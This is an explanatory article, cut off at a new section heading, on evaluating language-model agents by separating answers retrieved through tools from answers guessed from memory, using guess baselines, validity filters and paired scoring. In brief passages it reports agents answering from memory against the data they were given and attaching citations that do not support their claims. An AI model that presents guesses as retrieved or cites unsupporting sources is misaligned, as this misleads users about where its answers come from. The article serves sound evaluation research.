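# Telling retrieval from guesswork in evaluations of language-model agents: guess baselines and validity filters

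## What is the difference between retrieving an answer and guessing it?

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop, where it can call tools and read what they return before answering. A tool may be a search engine, a database, a page fetcher or a program that runs code, and each request to one is a tool call. A run is one attempt by one agent at one question, from prompt to final answer. A trace is the log of a run, containing every call, its arguments, what came back, and the answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls a run a "trial" and a trace a "transcript", while many papers call a trace a "trajectory".

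An agent can get a fact from two places. It can look the fact up, or it can draw on the model's parametric knowledge, which is whatever the model can state from its training alone. (The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.) Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, a study of agents that analyse biological data, put the arrangement into one line:

a = π_θ(x, τ)

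Here x is the question, τ is the record of calls and results so far, θ is the model's parameters, π is the agent and a is its answer. Tools can contribute to the answer only through τ, while information the model already had is stored in θ. The answer depends on both, so a correct answer does not show how much came from each.

An agent retrieves an answer when the answer depends on what the tool returned, and guesses when it would have given the same answer if the tool had returned nothing. "Guessing" here is broader than in everyday use, since it includes confidently recalling a well-known fact and ruling out wrong options on a multiple-choice test, as well as plain luck.

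A benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and the rule usually applies only to the final answer. It may measure correctness, overlap with a reference text, numeric error or a judge's grade, all called "answer quality" here. For a question with one objectively correct answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter, Anthropic considers an exact match with the answer key good enough, and checking for a match doesn't involve reading the agent's trace.

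### Four correct runs

Suppose the question is what year the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge near Edinburgh, opened. The correct answer is 1890. Four agents, each built on a different model, have access to a database of engineering works.

| What the agent did | What came back | Final answer | Grade | Same model without the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made no call | Nothing | 1890 | Correct | 1890 |
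| Sent a query | A timeout error | 1890 | Correct | 1890 |
| Sent a query | The bridge's record | 1890 | Correct | 1882 |
| Sent a query | The bridge's record | 1890 | Correct | 1890 |

The grader gives a score of four out of four, but only one agent learned anything from the database. Without it, that agent's model would have answered 1882, the year construction began. Someone who sees only the score will conclude that agents with this database answer such questions perfectly, and may well credit the database.

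An evaluator can find the missing call and the timeout by reading the traces, but cannot tell the agent that needed the record from the agent that already knew the date, since those two traces could match character for character. Only the last column distinguishes these two agents, and an evaluator who runs each agent once, with the tool attached, does not have that column.

All four cases occur in practice. A run with no call, even though tools were available, is called a zero-call run here. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, a benchmark of open biomedical research questions, found that DeepSeek-V4 answered 31.3% of 1,969 questions that way. Agents can also complete tasks despite failed calls. Amir H. (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, checked whether each successive call in a trace could execute, and found that agents following an unverified plan often finished more tasks than the others but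 produced far fewer fully executable traces. Other agents look up what they already know. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that agents that work with images make most of their tool calls on items the model gets right without tools, and *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that web search agents can often produce the correct answer before they search.

Zhang and Li describe a real case like the one in the table. They asked agents which of four marker genes identified endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in a human tendon. All sixteen runs, by six agents, gave the correct answer, PECAM1. Zhang and Li then ran the same agents on altered copies of the data. They deleted PECAM1 from one copy, and in another they swapped its values with those of PAX7, a muscle-cell marker, so that the data pointed to PAX7. An agent that takes its answer from the data should say that the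 question can't be answered from the first copy, and should answer PAX7 on the second. Three of the sixteen runs did both, while eleven gave PECAM1 on both copies. One agent noted that PECAM1 was missing from the dataset but chose it anyway, as "the only option left".

Over all 18 questions of this type, the agents built on Anthropic's Claude models scored 95% with the data and 83% with only the question and a short background. Only 41% of their runs were both correct and responsive to the two edits. Eighteen hand-edited questions is a small sample, so the exact percentages should not be generalized, but Zhang and Li's argument does not depend on the sample. For any trace and answer, one can describe two agents that would produce both on the original data but behave differently if the data changed. A grader that sees only the original run has identical inputs for the two agents and must score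 them the same. Even a complete trace of a single run therefore cannot establish where the answer came from.

Larger benchmarks that grade the process as well as the answer also find that good answers do not always come from a good process. In *AgriGym* (2026), which tests agents on farming consultations, 13.84% of 8,188 traces had an adequate answer but an inadequate process. In *GroundedVDR* (2026), where agents must combine a video with web research, the most accurate agent answered 76.0% of questions correctly but recovered only 32.0% of the web evidence listed as needed. This is weaker evidence of guessing than it seems, because an agent may reach a right answer through pages the benchmark does not list, but it does show that answer accuracy is a poor measure of how much of the listed evidence an agent found.

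### Why a correct guess is a problem

For many questions, a right answer is enough, whether the model looked it up or already knew it. A model that reliably knows a fact wastes time and money by looking it up, and *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) counts this as an error. Of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks, 250 are controls that the agent should answer directly, and Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 78% of these controls.

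The trouble is that people use a search benchmark's score to predict how an agent will perform when it needs to search, which is when the facts are private, new or surprising. Training can't give a model the contents of a customer's account or a price that changed this morning. Surprising facts are worse, because the model already has an answer and it is wrong. Soni built the other 750 tasks to test this case. A mock tool returns a value that differs from the one a model would plausibly remember, so an agent that relies on memory fails instead of passing unnoticed. The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used the returned value properly on 86.33% of these tasks and skipped the tool on 11.80%.

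How often guessing works varies greatly between question sets. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares agents on 830 hard search questions. On 366 of them, some agents found the key document and others did not. Agents that found it were right 73.8% of the time and the others only 2.2%, so guessing rarely worked on these questions. *DeepStress* (2026) replaced the search results with simulated ones in which every relevant document was false, and agents still correctly answered many questions from HotpotQA, an older question-answering benchmark. A high score on HotpotQA is therefore much weaker evidence of search ability than a similar score on the harder set.

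A guessed answer has no source for a reader to check, but an agent can still attach a citation to it. Jeong describes an agent that gave a roughly correct figure for the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine and cited a real, indexed article, which turned out to be an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. Among 4,649 citations that led to a real record, one judge model rated 15.9% as not supporting the claim they were attached to, and a second rated 10.6% that way. Medical experts have not yet determined which figure is more accurate. A wrong citation leaves the reader unable to verify the answer from the cited source, but it does not prove that the agent guessed, since the agent may have searched properly and then mixed up its references.

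A successful search does not by itself show that an agent retrieved its answer rather than guessed it. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) uses "grounding" to mean giving a model external evidence so that it doesn't have to rely on memory alone, and warns that retrieval does not guarantee this, because the documents may be stale, irrelevant or incomplete.

### What goes into an agent's score

A score depends on more than the model's memory and the tool. It also depends on the harness, which is the software between the model and the tool that writes the prompt, offers the tools, passes calls on, handles errors and decides when to stop. The environment matters too, meaning whatever the tool reaches, such as the live web or a frozen collection of documents. Anthropic says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. Such an evaluation unavoidably includes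 the environment as well.

The harness can change a score substantially. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran three models in three harnesses on 100 software-repair tasks. Changing the harness with the same model moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model in the same harness. Results were similar on *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, where changing the harness moved the score by 11.0 points and changing the model moved it by 5.1 to 6.0.

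*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds the opposite. Across many benchmarks, the spread between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the spread between the best and worst harness. The choice of models helps reconcile the two findings. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked models of nearly equal strength, and they restrict their thesis to such models on long tasks. When a weak model is compared with a strong one, the choice of model will naturally matter more than the choice of harness. Some reported harness effects are also noisy. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one setting moved a model's average reward by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the test used only 15 tasks with a single attempt at each, and the noise between attempts was 0.133.

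The harness also affects guessing in a way these totals do not capture. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard prompt of smolagents, an open-source harness. The prompt tells the model to call a tool only when needed and otherwise to try to solve the task itself, so the number of zero-call runs will partly reflect that instruction. Smolagents also labels a failed call as an error, while other harnesses leave the error as ordinary text in the conversation. This difference may well affect whether the model tries again or answers from memory.

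The environment alone can determine the outcome. Zhu and colleagues gave one agent the same prompts and tools twice, once on the live web and once on saved copies of the relevant pages. One question led, through the Philippines and its president, to the name of an English school's current headmaster. With the saved pages, the agent found the name in eight steps. On the live web, the school's site refused every request. Late in that run, the agent's search queries contained the right name, so it had in effect guessed the answer. But it had no page to confirm the name, so it did not commit to an answer, ran out of steps and scored zero. It would have received full marks for writing the name down. Under final-answer scoring, an agent that answers anyway after hitting an error does better than one that holds back.

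### Two questions to put to a score

A score thus depends on the model, the harness and the environment together. To credit part of it to the tool, an evaluator has to keep the other parts as constant as possible and check that the tool worked at all. Two methods serve these purposes.

The guess baseline, also called the "closed-book" or "no-tool" baseline, is the score that the same model gets on the same questions when it must answer without any interaction. The agent's score minus this baseline is the lift. The guess baseline differs from the chance floor, which is the score of a system that knows nothing, such as one that answers at random. On single-answer questions with four options, the chance floor is 25%. Zhang and Li's agents scored 83% without data, far above that floor, and most of the difference comes from knowledge or from eliminating implausible options.

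Researchers already use no-retrieval baselines to choose models for their experiments. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) studies how to divide work among search agents and uses a model to write the final answers from the evidence they collect. Without retrieval, DeepSeek matched the answer key exactly on 36.65% of 3,869 questions, and Qwen3-32B on 18.58%. The study chose Qwen on the grounds that, with DeepSeek, the effect of better searching could not be separated from what the model already knew. The choice is sensible, but Qwen still answered 18.58% of the questions without retrieval, which hardly confirms the paper's claim that its correct answers depend on the evidence.

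The validity filter checks whether the tool returned any content. A tool call counts as a valid interaction if it was well formed, the system executed it, and it returned non-empty content without an error. The filter either limits the analysis to runs with at least one valid interaction or counts only the valid interactions.

In the Forth Bridge example, the baseline is three out of four, which leaves a lift of 25 points. The filter removes the agent that made no call and the agent that got a timeout, and keeps the two that received the record. One of those two already knew the date, and the evaluator needs the baseline to find out which. With four made-up runs, the evaluator can compare each answer with its closed-book counterpart. A published baseline is normally an average over hundreds of questions, so a reader can see how much of the score was available without the tool, but not which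 correct answers those were.

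## How is a guess baseline built?

To get a guess baseline, an evaluator has to run the task in a second experimental condition, or arm, where the model has no tools. Papers call this arm "closed-book", "no-tool", "prior-only" or "zero-shot". Some of these labels cover quite different set-ups, so a reader has to check what the model received.

Comparing a model's scores with and without tools is about as old as tool-using language models. *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) introduced an agent loop that many agents still follow, in which the model writes out a thought before each tool call. On HotpotQA, the model matched the answer key on 27.4% of questions when it could search Wikipedia and on 29.4% when it only reasoned from memory. Without the second score, the first could be mistaken for evidence that searching helped. *Toolformer* (Schick et al., 2023) describes a model trained to write its own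 tool calls and tested both with the calls working and with the calls blocked.

### Setting up the two arms

To build a guess baseline for an agent with a search engine, an evaluator starts from the agent's own configuration and removes as little as possible. The baseline has to use the same model version and settings, including how much the model may reason before it answers, because a copy that reasoned less would guess worse and make the search engine look more useful. Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, which tested agents on a set of physics puzzles called Interphyre. The agent places one red ball in a two-dimensional scene so that gravity brings two target objects into contact. In the main comparison, both arms used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same temperature (a setting for how random the output is) and the same limit on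 reply length.

The questions given to the model with and without tools have to match one for one. Jeong compared GLM-5.1 with and without tools on 656 matched biomedical questions, using a rubric that lists what an answer must mention, avoid, acknowledge and support with evidence. The model scored at least as high without tools on every type of criterion. It scored 40.2 without tools and 32.5 with them for facts to mention, and 19.3 and 17.1 for citing real supporting evidence, where a search tool should help most. Because the questions match, an easier selection can't explain the result. The model without tools also didn't gain mainly by admitting ignorance, since the criterion that rewards such admissions showed the smallest difference, 7.5 without tools and 5.5 with them.

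The answer format and the grader should also match in both arms. On a multiple-choice question, a grader can read the model's first token (the first chunk of text) or look for a final line with the chosen letter. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) recommends scoring both ways and reporting the difference. An agent that has just read three pages of search results may well write a sentence before it gives its letter, while the same model without tools gives the letter at once. If the grader misses the letter in one arm, it will produce a difference unrelated to the tool.

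Next, the evaluator removes the tools. The quick way is to tell the model not to use them. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tests five prompts that range from "tool use is mandatory" to "do not use any tools", each with three random seeds. But the model may disobey such an instruction, and the instruction itself reminds the model of tools it might have used. It is safer to delete the tool definitions from the request, along with every sentence that refers to the tools. A leftover line such as "search before you answer" can lead the model to refuse, or to make up a search result and answer from that. Chandra and colleagues wrote the prompt for their non-interactive arm from scratch so that no wording would carry over from the agent's prompt.

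Rewriting the prompt makes the arms differ in wording as well as in tools. To control for this, evaluators can run both arms under several wordings and check whether the difference between them persists. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* also recommends adding an arm that gives the model the tool's report as text, so it doesn't have to call the tool. If a model performs consistently when given the report but erratically when it has to call the tool, it has trouble obtaining reports, which alone isn't evidence about what the model knows.

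The prompt must then ask for an answer. Chandra and colleagues asked for two or three sentences of reasoning followed by exact coordinates, and counted unparseable replies as failures. On Catapult, one of the two hardest puzzles, all 50 replies contained a usable placement, and every placement failed. The count of usable replies shows that the 0% success rate came from wrong guesses rather than refusals.

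A guess baseline needs several samples per question. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, with or without the tool. In a single pair of runs, there is a one in four chance that the agent will be right and the guess wrong, even though the tool contributed nothing. With five or ten samples in each arm, the evaluator can compare success rates instead of single outcomes. The evaluator should average the samples rather than count a question as guessable if any sample is right, because a system that picks at random among four options will be right at least once in five tries 76% of the time.

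Finally, the evaluator stores every answer and grade in both arms, with the question's identifier and the sample number, since an average hides them.

### What the model is allowed to see

Three controls often pass for one another, and they differ in how much information they leave in place.

A chance floor is the score that random valid responses earn under the scoring rule, so it doesn't measure what a model knows. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ten psychology experiments in a web browser. Its Random Agent contains no language model and presses a random valid key on each trial. It averages 31.31 out of 100, and about half of that is credit for finishing the experiments, which the script always does. Language models can score lower. One of the four main models ended many sessions early and averaged 26.4. On a foraging task, all four scored below the floor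 because they almost never left one patch to look for a better one.

A guess baseline, in the strict sense, is the guess a model makes from the question and any background supplied with it. An early example is the NoDataGuess arm of *DiscoveryBench* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent has to find a relationship in a dataset, such as how urban land use affected plant invasions in Catalonia. NoDataGuess gives the model the goal and a description of the dataset but withholds the data, to measure how much the model remembers of the published studies. Llama-3 scored 11.5 out of 100 without the data, and between 11.5 and 13.5 in three ordinary agent set-ups with the data.

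*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) builds the same control into a newer benchmark, where the agent has to work out a scientific law and submit it as a formula. Under its Prior-only protocol, the model receives the task description but no observations. Some of the laws are classical, and others come from papers published between April 30 and September 15, 2026. GPT-6 Astra earned a prediction score of 0.639 out of 1 on the classical laws and 0.319 on the recent ones when it had to build the formula without a list of candidates. Familiarity probably accounts for much of that gap, although the recent laws may also be harder to infer from a description.

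The third control is a guess after a fixed observation. In a protocol from Zhao and colleagues, the model gets a batch of observations chosen in advance, four in the main results. In Chandra and colleagues' version, the harness inspects the scene once and pastes a table of positions and sizes into the prompt, and the model commits to one placement. On a puzzle called Down to Earth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 68% of scenes this way, against 8% for random valid placements. This control measures only how much the agent gains by trying things and watching what happens. It doesn't measure what the model can do blind, because the table is already the output of a tool. For a search agent, the equivalent would be to paste in the results of one fixed query.

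The label "zero-shot" can refer to different controls. Chandra and colleagues use it for the single-look arm on Interphyre, but on another benchmark, DiscoverPhysics, they use it for their agent without its bank of learned skills. That agent still runs experiments.

### Lift, rescaled gain and the paired table

Let A be the share of questions the agent gets right and G the share the guess gets right. Suppose A = 0.62 and G = 0.45.

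lift = A − G = 0.62 − 0.45 = 0.17

rescaled gain = (A − G) / (1 − G) = 0.17 / 0.55 ≈ 0.31

The guess is wrong on 55% of the questions, and the agent's net improvement is 31% of that 55%. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for chance. If the best possible score is not 1, that score replaces the 1 in the denominator.

Lift and rescaled gain can support different conclusions. When GPT-6 Astra could choose its own experiments in SciGame, its score rose to 0.999 on the classical laws and 0.998 on the recent ones. The lifts are 0.360 and 0.679, so the experiments added nearly twice as much on the recent laws. The rescaled gain is 0.997 for both sets, because the agent closed nearly all of the gap between its guess score and a perfect score. Lift is more useful for measuring how much of a score depends on the tool, and rescaled gain for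 judging how well the agent used the room for improvement. But when the guess is already good, small differences in score change the rescaled gain a lot. With G at 0.95, a score of 0.96 gives a rescaled gain of 0.20, and a score of 0.94 gives −0.20.

Subtracting the guess baseline from a model's score can give a negative value. On the classical laws, Qwen3.7 Plus scored 0.560 with no observations and 0.366 when it chose its own experiments. An evaluator who saw only the 0.366 might have credited all of it to the experiments.

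A similar formula appears in Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*. They ask whether an agent can build a cheap program that handles millions of near-identical items, and they report a relative gain:

r = (s − b) / (a − b)

Here s is the agent's score, a is the score of a perfect answer sheet and b is a baseline. With a = 1 and b = G, this is the rescaled gain. But their b comes from answers that carry no information, such as an empty string, a random label or a confidence of 0.5. One of their tasks is to detect AI-written text, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 5's programs averaged 0.713 there, for a relative gain of 0.43. That figure corrects only for chance, so whatever the model already knew about spotting AI text counts as part of the gain.

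Neither lift nor rescaled gain tells an evaluator how many questions the agent got right that the guess got wrong. Call that share x, and let y be the share that only the guess got right. Questions that both arms got right cancel out of the difference, so:

A − G = x − y

Since y can't be negative, x is at least A − G (or zero, if the lift is negative). And x can't exceed A, the share the agent got right at all, or 1 − G, the share the guess got wrong. Hence:

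A − G ≤ x ≤ min(A, 1 − G)

With the example figures, x lies anywhere between 0.17 and 0.55. The table shows the two extremes for 100 questions.

| | Smallest x | Largest x |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 7 |
| Only the agent right | 17 | 55 |
| Only the guess right | 0 | 38 |
| Neither right | 38 | 0 |
| Agent's score | 62 | 62 |
| Guess baseline | 45 | 45 |

In the left column, the agent keeps every answer the model got right by itself and adds 17. In the right column, it gains 55 but loses 38 that the model got right by itself, which would be a worrying result for a search tool. The published totals are identical, but an evaluator who stored the results per question can distinguish the two cases by counting gains and losses.

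Pairing also determines how precisely the evaluator knows the lift. With one answer per question in each arm and n questions, the standard error is √((x + y − (x − y)²) / n). On 400 questions, it is 1.9 points in the left column and 4.7 in the right. Someone who has only the totals and treats the two arms as unrelated samples would calculate 3.5 points for both columns, which is too high for the left and too low for the right.

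Even when x is counted, it is not the share of answers the agent retrieved, because the guess will have been wrong by chance on some of those questions. This is the reason for taking several samples.

### Forcing an answer or allowing "I don't know"

Models differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm reports the share on which the model guessed instead of declining. That share was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", November 2026). It was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon ("Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...", October 2026).

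If the baseline allows abstention, a model's readiness to guess affects its score. Suppose two models each know the answers to 40 out of 100 four-option questions. If one guesses on the other 60 and the other declines, the first will score about 55 and the second 40. Something similar happened in DiscoveryBench, where GPT-4o refused to guess without the data and scored 0.0, while Llama-3 guessed and scored 11.5. GPT-4o's ordinary agents scored about 15.5 with the data, so its lift looks like 15.5 points, but we can't tell how much of that it would have scored by guessing. Using GPT-4o's zero as the baseline for Llama-3 would be even more misleading, because Llama-3 could get almost all of its score without the data. Each model needs its own baseline, with refusals reported in a separate column.

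Counting abstentions as wrong can reverse the ranking of two models, as figures in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) show. Pathirage and Srijomkwan wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about facts in news articles from November 17 and 18, 2025, which to their knowledge postdate the training of the five models they tested. Each question has four substantive options and a fifth, "Not enough information to answer". Without search, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 47 questions, abstained on the rest and scored 19%, while Mistral Small answered 113 and scored 39%. On the questions they answered, however, Claude was right 79% of the time and Mistral 69%.

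The effect of forcing an answer can be estimated by replacing each abstention with a random pick among the four options. Claude's expected score would then have been about 38% and Mistral's about 50%, which would have narrowed the gap from 20 points to 12. GPT-5 mini scored 37% without search and 83% with it, a lift of 46 points. With random picks replacing abstentions in both arms, its expected scores would have been about 49% and 87%, a lift of about 37 points. Random picks are a conservative assumption, because a model that abstains might still beat chance if forced to answer.

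(An accuracy of 69% to 79% on news the models had supposedly never seen is odd in itself. Either earlier reports foreshadowed some of the events, which Pathirage and Srijomkwan cannot rule out, or the models could eliminate the wrong options.)

For most benchmarks, forcing the model to answer is the better default. When an abstention counts as a wrong answer, an agent has every reason to guess, so the baseline should be able to guess too. A forced baseline also comes closest to what an evaluator wants to subtract, which is the score the model would have got without the tool, including lucky guesses. Allowing abstention makes sense when the benchmark rewards an agent for declining, or when the product under test is supposed to decline. The rule has to be the same with and without the tool. An evaluator who can't decide can ask for a best answer and, on a separate line, whether the model would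 rather have declined, then calculate both scores from one set of replies.

A penalty for wrong answers doesn't necessarily remove the advantage of guessing. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026), a benchmark of questions about long case files, offers an option to abstain and subtracts 0.2 for a wrong answer to a single-choice question. With four options, a model that picks at random would still gain 0.10 per question on average (0.25 − 0.75 × 0.2), so a model that guesses freely will outscore one with the same knowledge that doesn't.

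### Using the baseline to remove questions

A benchmark's builders can delete the questions that models can guess instead of subtracting the guess baseline from the score. Moharir and colleagues started with 1,604 questions about criminal, medical and financial cases, with case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens each. They asked three models every question without the case file and removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly, which left 1,414.

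The filter partly selects on luck, so the guess baseline on the remaining questions is not as close to zero as it seems, and the score can't be interpreted without it. The case files are synthetic, so no model can remember the events. A model that answers correctly without the file must rely on the wording of the question, general expectations about such cases, or chance. Suppose that three models know nothing and pick at random on 1,000 four-option questions. At least two of them will choose the right answer on about 156 questions, and the filter will delete those although they were no easier to guess than the others. On the remaining 844, each model's recorded accuracy will be about 16.7%. If the evaluator asks the same models again, they will score about 25%, because the filter removed lucky answers from the record without changing the questions that remain.

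These percentages don't carry over to RECON, which mixes multiple-choice questions with integers, orderings and free text, where luck plays a smaller part, but the bias runs in the same direction. The closed-book scores that the filter recorded will understate how well the same models can guess on the 1,414 questions it kept. The rule also keeps any question that only one of the three models got right, and a model outside the panel may guess well where the panel did not. Apart from a control that received the underlying facts in structured form, no system got more than 22.4% of the questions strictly right, so a leftover guess rate of even 5% would make up a noticeable part of the best result.

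The builders can fix this with little effort. After filtering, they can run a new closed-book test on the surviving questions, with new samples and every model they intend to evaluate, and publish the result next to the scores. They should repeat the test for later models, because newer models may easily guess the answer to a question that three earlier models could not.

### When the arms differ in more than the tool

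A lift has a clear meaning only if nothing but the tool changed, which is hard for even careful people to guarantee. Pathirage and Srijomkwan meant to send every model the same prompts, with one extra sentence in the search arm telling the model to search only for current information or obscure facts. When they audited their code, they found that GPT-5 mini had not received the shared instructions in either arm, or the extra sentence in the search arm. Grok 4 Fast had received a stray line about extracting "invoice data into JSON", but only in the search arm.

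The larger problem was how the answers reached the grader. Without search, every model replied in a single call that returned its choice in a fixed format. With search, three of the five models first wrote a free-text answer, and a second call converted that text into a choice. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small, the second call did not include the question or the options. If the first reply was cut short, the converter could turn it into an abstention. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 19% without search and 26% with it, and it abstained on 70% of the questions with search. Search may hardly have helped it, or it may have found answers that were lost in the conversion. Pathirage and Srijomkwan could not rule out the second explanation, and they deserve credit for publishing the audit, since few readers would have suspected the problem from the results table.

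Building a baseline includes reading the code and the exact text sent to the model in each arm. It also helps to run the guess arm through the agent's own pipeline with the tools removed, so that any conversion step applies to both arms. If the guess score changes noticeably, the pipeline was contributing to the agent's lift over the baseline.

The agent and the guess baseline can also differ in effort. An agent that makes twenty calls has twenty chances to reconsider, so some of its advantage may come from the extra thinking. Chandra and colleagues tested this on Catapult by giving a frontier reasoning model more effort but no tools. It used 287,000 reasoning tokens on the 50 scenes and solved none of them, and on 13 it ran out of budget before committing to a placement. An ordinary ReAct agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could run simulations, solved 11%. On this puzzle, then, more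 deliberation does not substitute for running simulations, which is a stronger finding than the 0% baseline alone would have provided.

### What a low guess score leaves open

A high guess score shows directly that the model can get the answers without the tool. A low score is weaker evidence, because the model may have refused, as GPT-4o did, or the prompt may have failed to draw out something the model knows. The model may also have lacked a calculation rather than a fact, in which case a code interpreter would have worked as well as a search engine.

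A guess baseline that fails doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts, because a shortcut may be visible only when all of the input is present. Researchers had met this problem years earlier in tests of reading comprehension. They would hide part of the input, such as the passage a question was about, and take the dataset to be sound if a model could no longer answer. *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed that this inference fails, using a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. A model that saw one sentence, plus a few trivial patterns from the other, solved 15% of the examples that earlier work had classed as hard.

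The same can happen with a search engine. Suppose the right answer to most questions in a set is the name that occurs most often on the first page of results. A model without search can't exploit this, so the guess baseline will be low and the lift will be large. But an agent that counts names will still score high without understanding any of the sources.

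## Why can an agent that never calls a tool look competitive?

Researchers met this problem before language-model agents were common, in a task introduced by *Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017). An agent starts at a random spot in a simulated house and gets a question such as "What color is the car?" It has no map and sees only what its camera shows, so it has to move through the house to find the car before it answers. Moving and looking correspond to tool calls, so an agent that answers from its starting point has made none.

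Das and colleagues produced the questions from templates, partly to control the mix of answers and stop agents from exploiting patterns in the data, but enough patterns remained for guessing to be competitive. In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that reads the words of the question, never sees the house and picks from a fixed list of answers. It beat the existing agents from every starting distance, except that the best agent did better when it started only ten steps from the object.

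A cruder method, which finds the most similar question in the training data and gives the most frequent answer to it, did nearly as well, with 48.45% accuracy. The best agent scored 53.58% from ten steps away and 44.32% from fifty. The lookup works because all but 6 of the 933 test questions also occur in the training data, and some answers to a given question are much more common than others. Perfect exploration would not have added much. When Anand and colleagues gave a vision model the last five frames of an ideal route, it scored about 56%, roughly 8 points more than the lookup.

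Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019), in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*, replied that answer accuracy should not be the only measure. They proposed also scoring how many metres closer the agent gets to the object, since a blind model can only move at random and will do badly on that. They found that agents in unfamiliar houses hardly ever reached a place from which they could see the object, which helps explain why exploring had added so little. A distance score is an improvement, but it shows only that the agent reached the object, and the agent could still answer from habit.

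### An agent that reached none of its targets

*Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) audited agents on a new benchmark, scoring navigation and question answering separately. In each of 200 episodes, an agent had to find an object in a simulated house and then answer multiple-choice questions about what lies along a reference route to it. The same small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered all 800 questions with different amounts of evidence.

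| Condition | What the model had when answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Nothing | 33.0% |
| Options only | The answer options | 39.0% |
| Blind | The question, the options and the name of the target's room | 45.4% |
| Agent | The question, the options and images from its own walk | 45.5% |
| Replay | The question, the options and selected images from the reference route | 57.4% |

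The agent reached none of its 200 targets and moved 1.03 metres on average. Every action it chose was in the correct format, so a format check would not have revealed a problem.

The images changed the agent's answers without improving them overall. Calculated from the published percentages, the agent got about 42 more questions right than the blind control across four of the eight question types and about 41 fewer across three others, so their near-identical totals are partly a coincidence. The agent scored 61.8% against the control's 36.3% on whether an object had disappeared from view by the end of the route, but 40.7% against 57.5% on whether an object existed at all. This may be because a model with a few pictures of a single room tends to answer that things are absent, which helps with the first kind of question and hurts with the second.

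The blind control's prompt also named the target's room, a clue the agent lacked. On questions about which room held an object, the control scored 65.0% and the agent scored 46.3%. A strict guess baseline would omit the room label. It might score lower, which would give the agent a small positive lift, but Garg and colleagues also saw the label mislead the model, so omitting it could instead raise the baseline's score.

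The harness's stopping rule also affects how far the audit's results apply to agents in general. The harness ended an episode after eight steps without a change of position, and turning on the spot counted as such a step. This rule ended 172 of the 200 episodes, so the agent might have seen more with a higher limit.

The replay score is also flawed, because on questions about how many rooms the robot entered, the number of images supplied often equals the answer. A rule that only counts the images scores 59.5% on these questions. They account for about 5 of the 11.9 points that separate the replay from the agent. The reference route clearly holds useful evidence, but the 11.9-point gap overstates how much the model gained by looking at it.

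### Predictable answers

A question tests tool use only if the model would probably get it wrong without the tool. Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, measured how much this matters. They invented an insurance company with its own rules about which businesses to insure and on what terms, made the rules and data available only through tools, and tested 13 models on 300 tasks.

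Afterwards they measured how predictable each reference answer was. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the facts of each case and the reference answer, but not the company's guidelines or database, and asked them to rate how surprising the answer was from 1 to 5. Accuracy fell sharply across the 13 models as the average surprise rating rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly all of the least surprising tasks right, but 66% of the most surprising ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell only from 92% to 88%.

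On a test with only the unsurprising tasks, Haiku would have looked at least as good as Sonnet. Every agent had the tools throughout, so this comparison is not a guess baseline. The tasks with surprising answers may also be harder. To decide whether an applicant counts as a small business, for example, the agent has to convert between the 2022 and 2012 versions of an industry code before it can look up the right threshold. And the two models that rated surprise agreed only modestly (a rank correlation of 0.34). Still, the wrong answers seem to come from general knowledge. When the task was to recommend insurance products, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano erred 58% to 66% of the time by naming products the company doesn't sell. Across the models, all the invented products that Dsouza and colleagues found were common in the industry. At a more typical insurer, the same recommendations might have been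 correct, which would have hidden the fact that they didn't come from the guidelines.

An agent that skips its tools can fail when the company's rules are unusual. In one pair of runs, GPT-5 Nano wrote more than 7,000 tokens of reasoning and questions to the user, made no tool call and got the task wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 made one successful call, wrote fewer than 400 tokens and got it right.

### Few possible answers and generous marking

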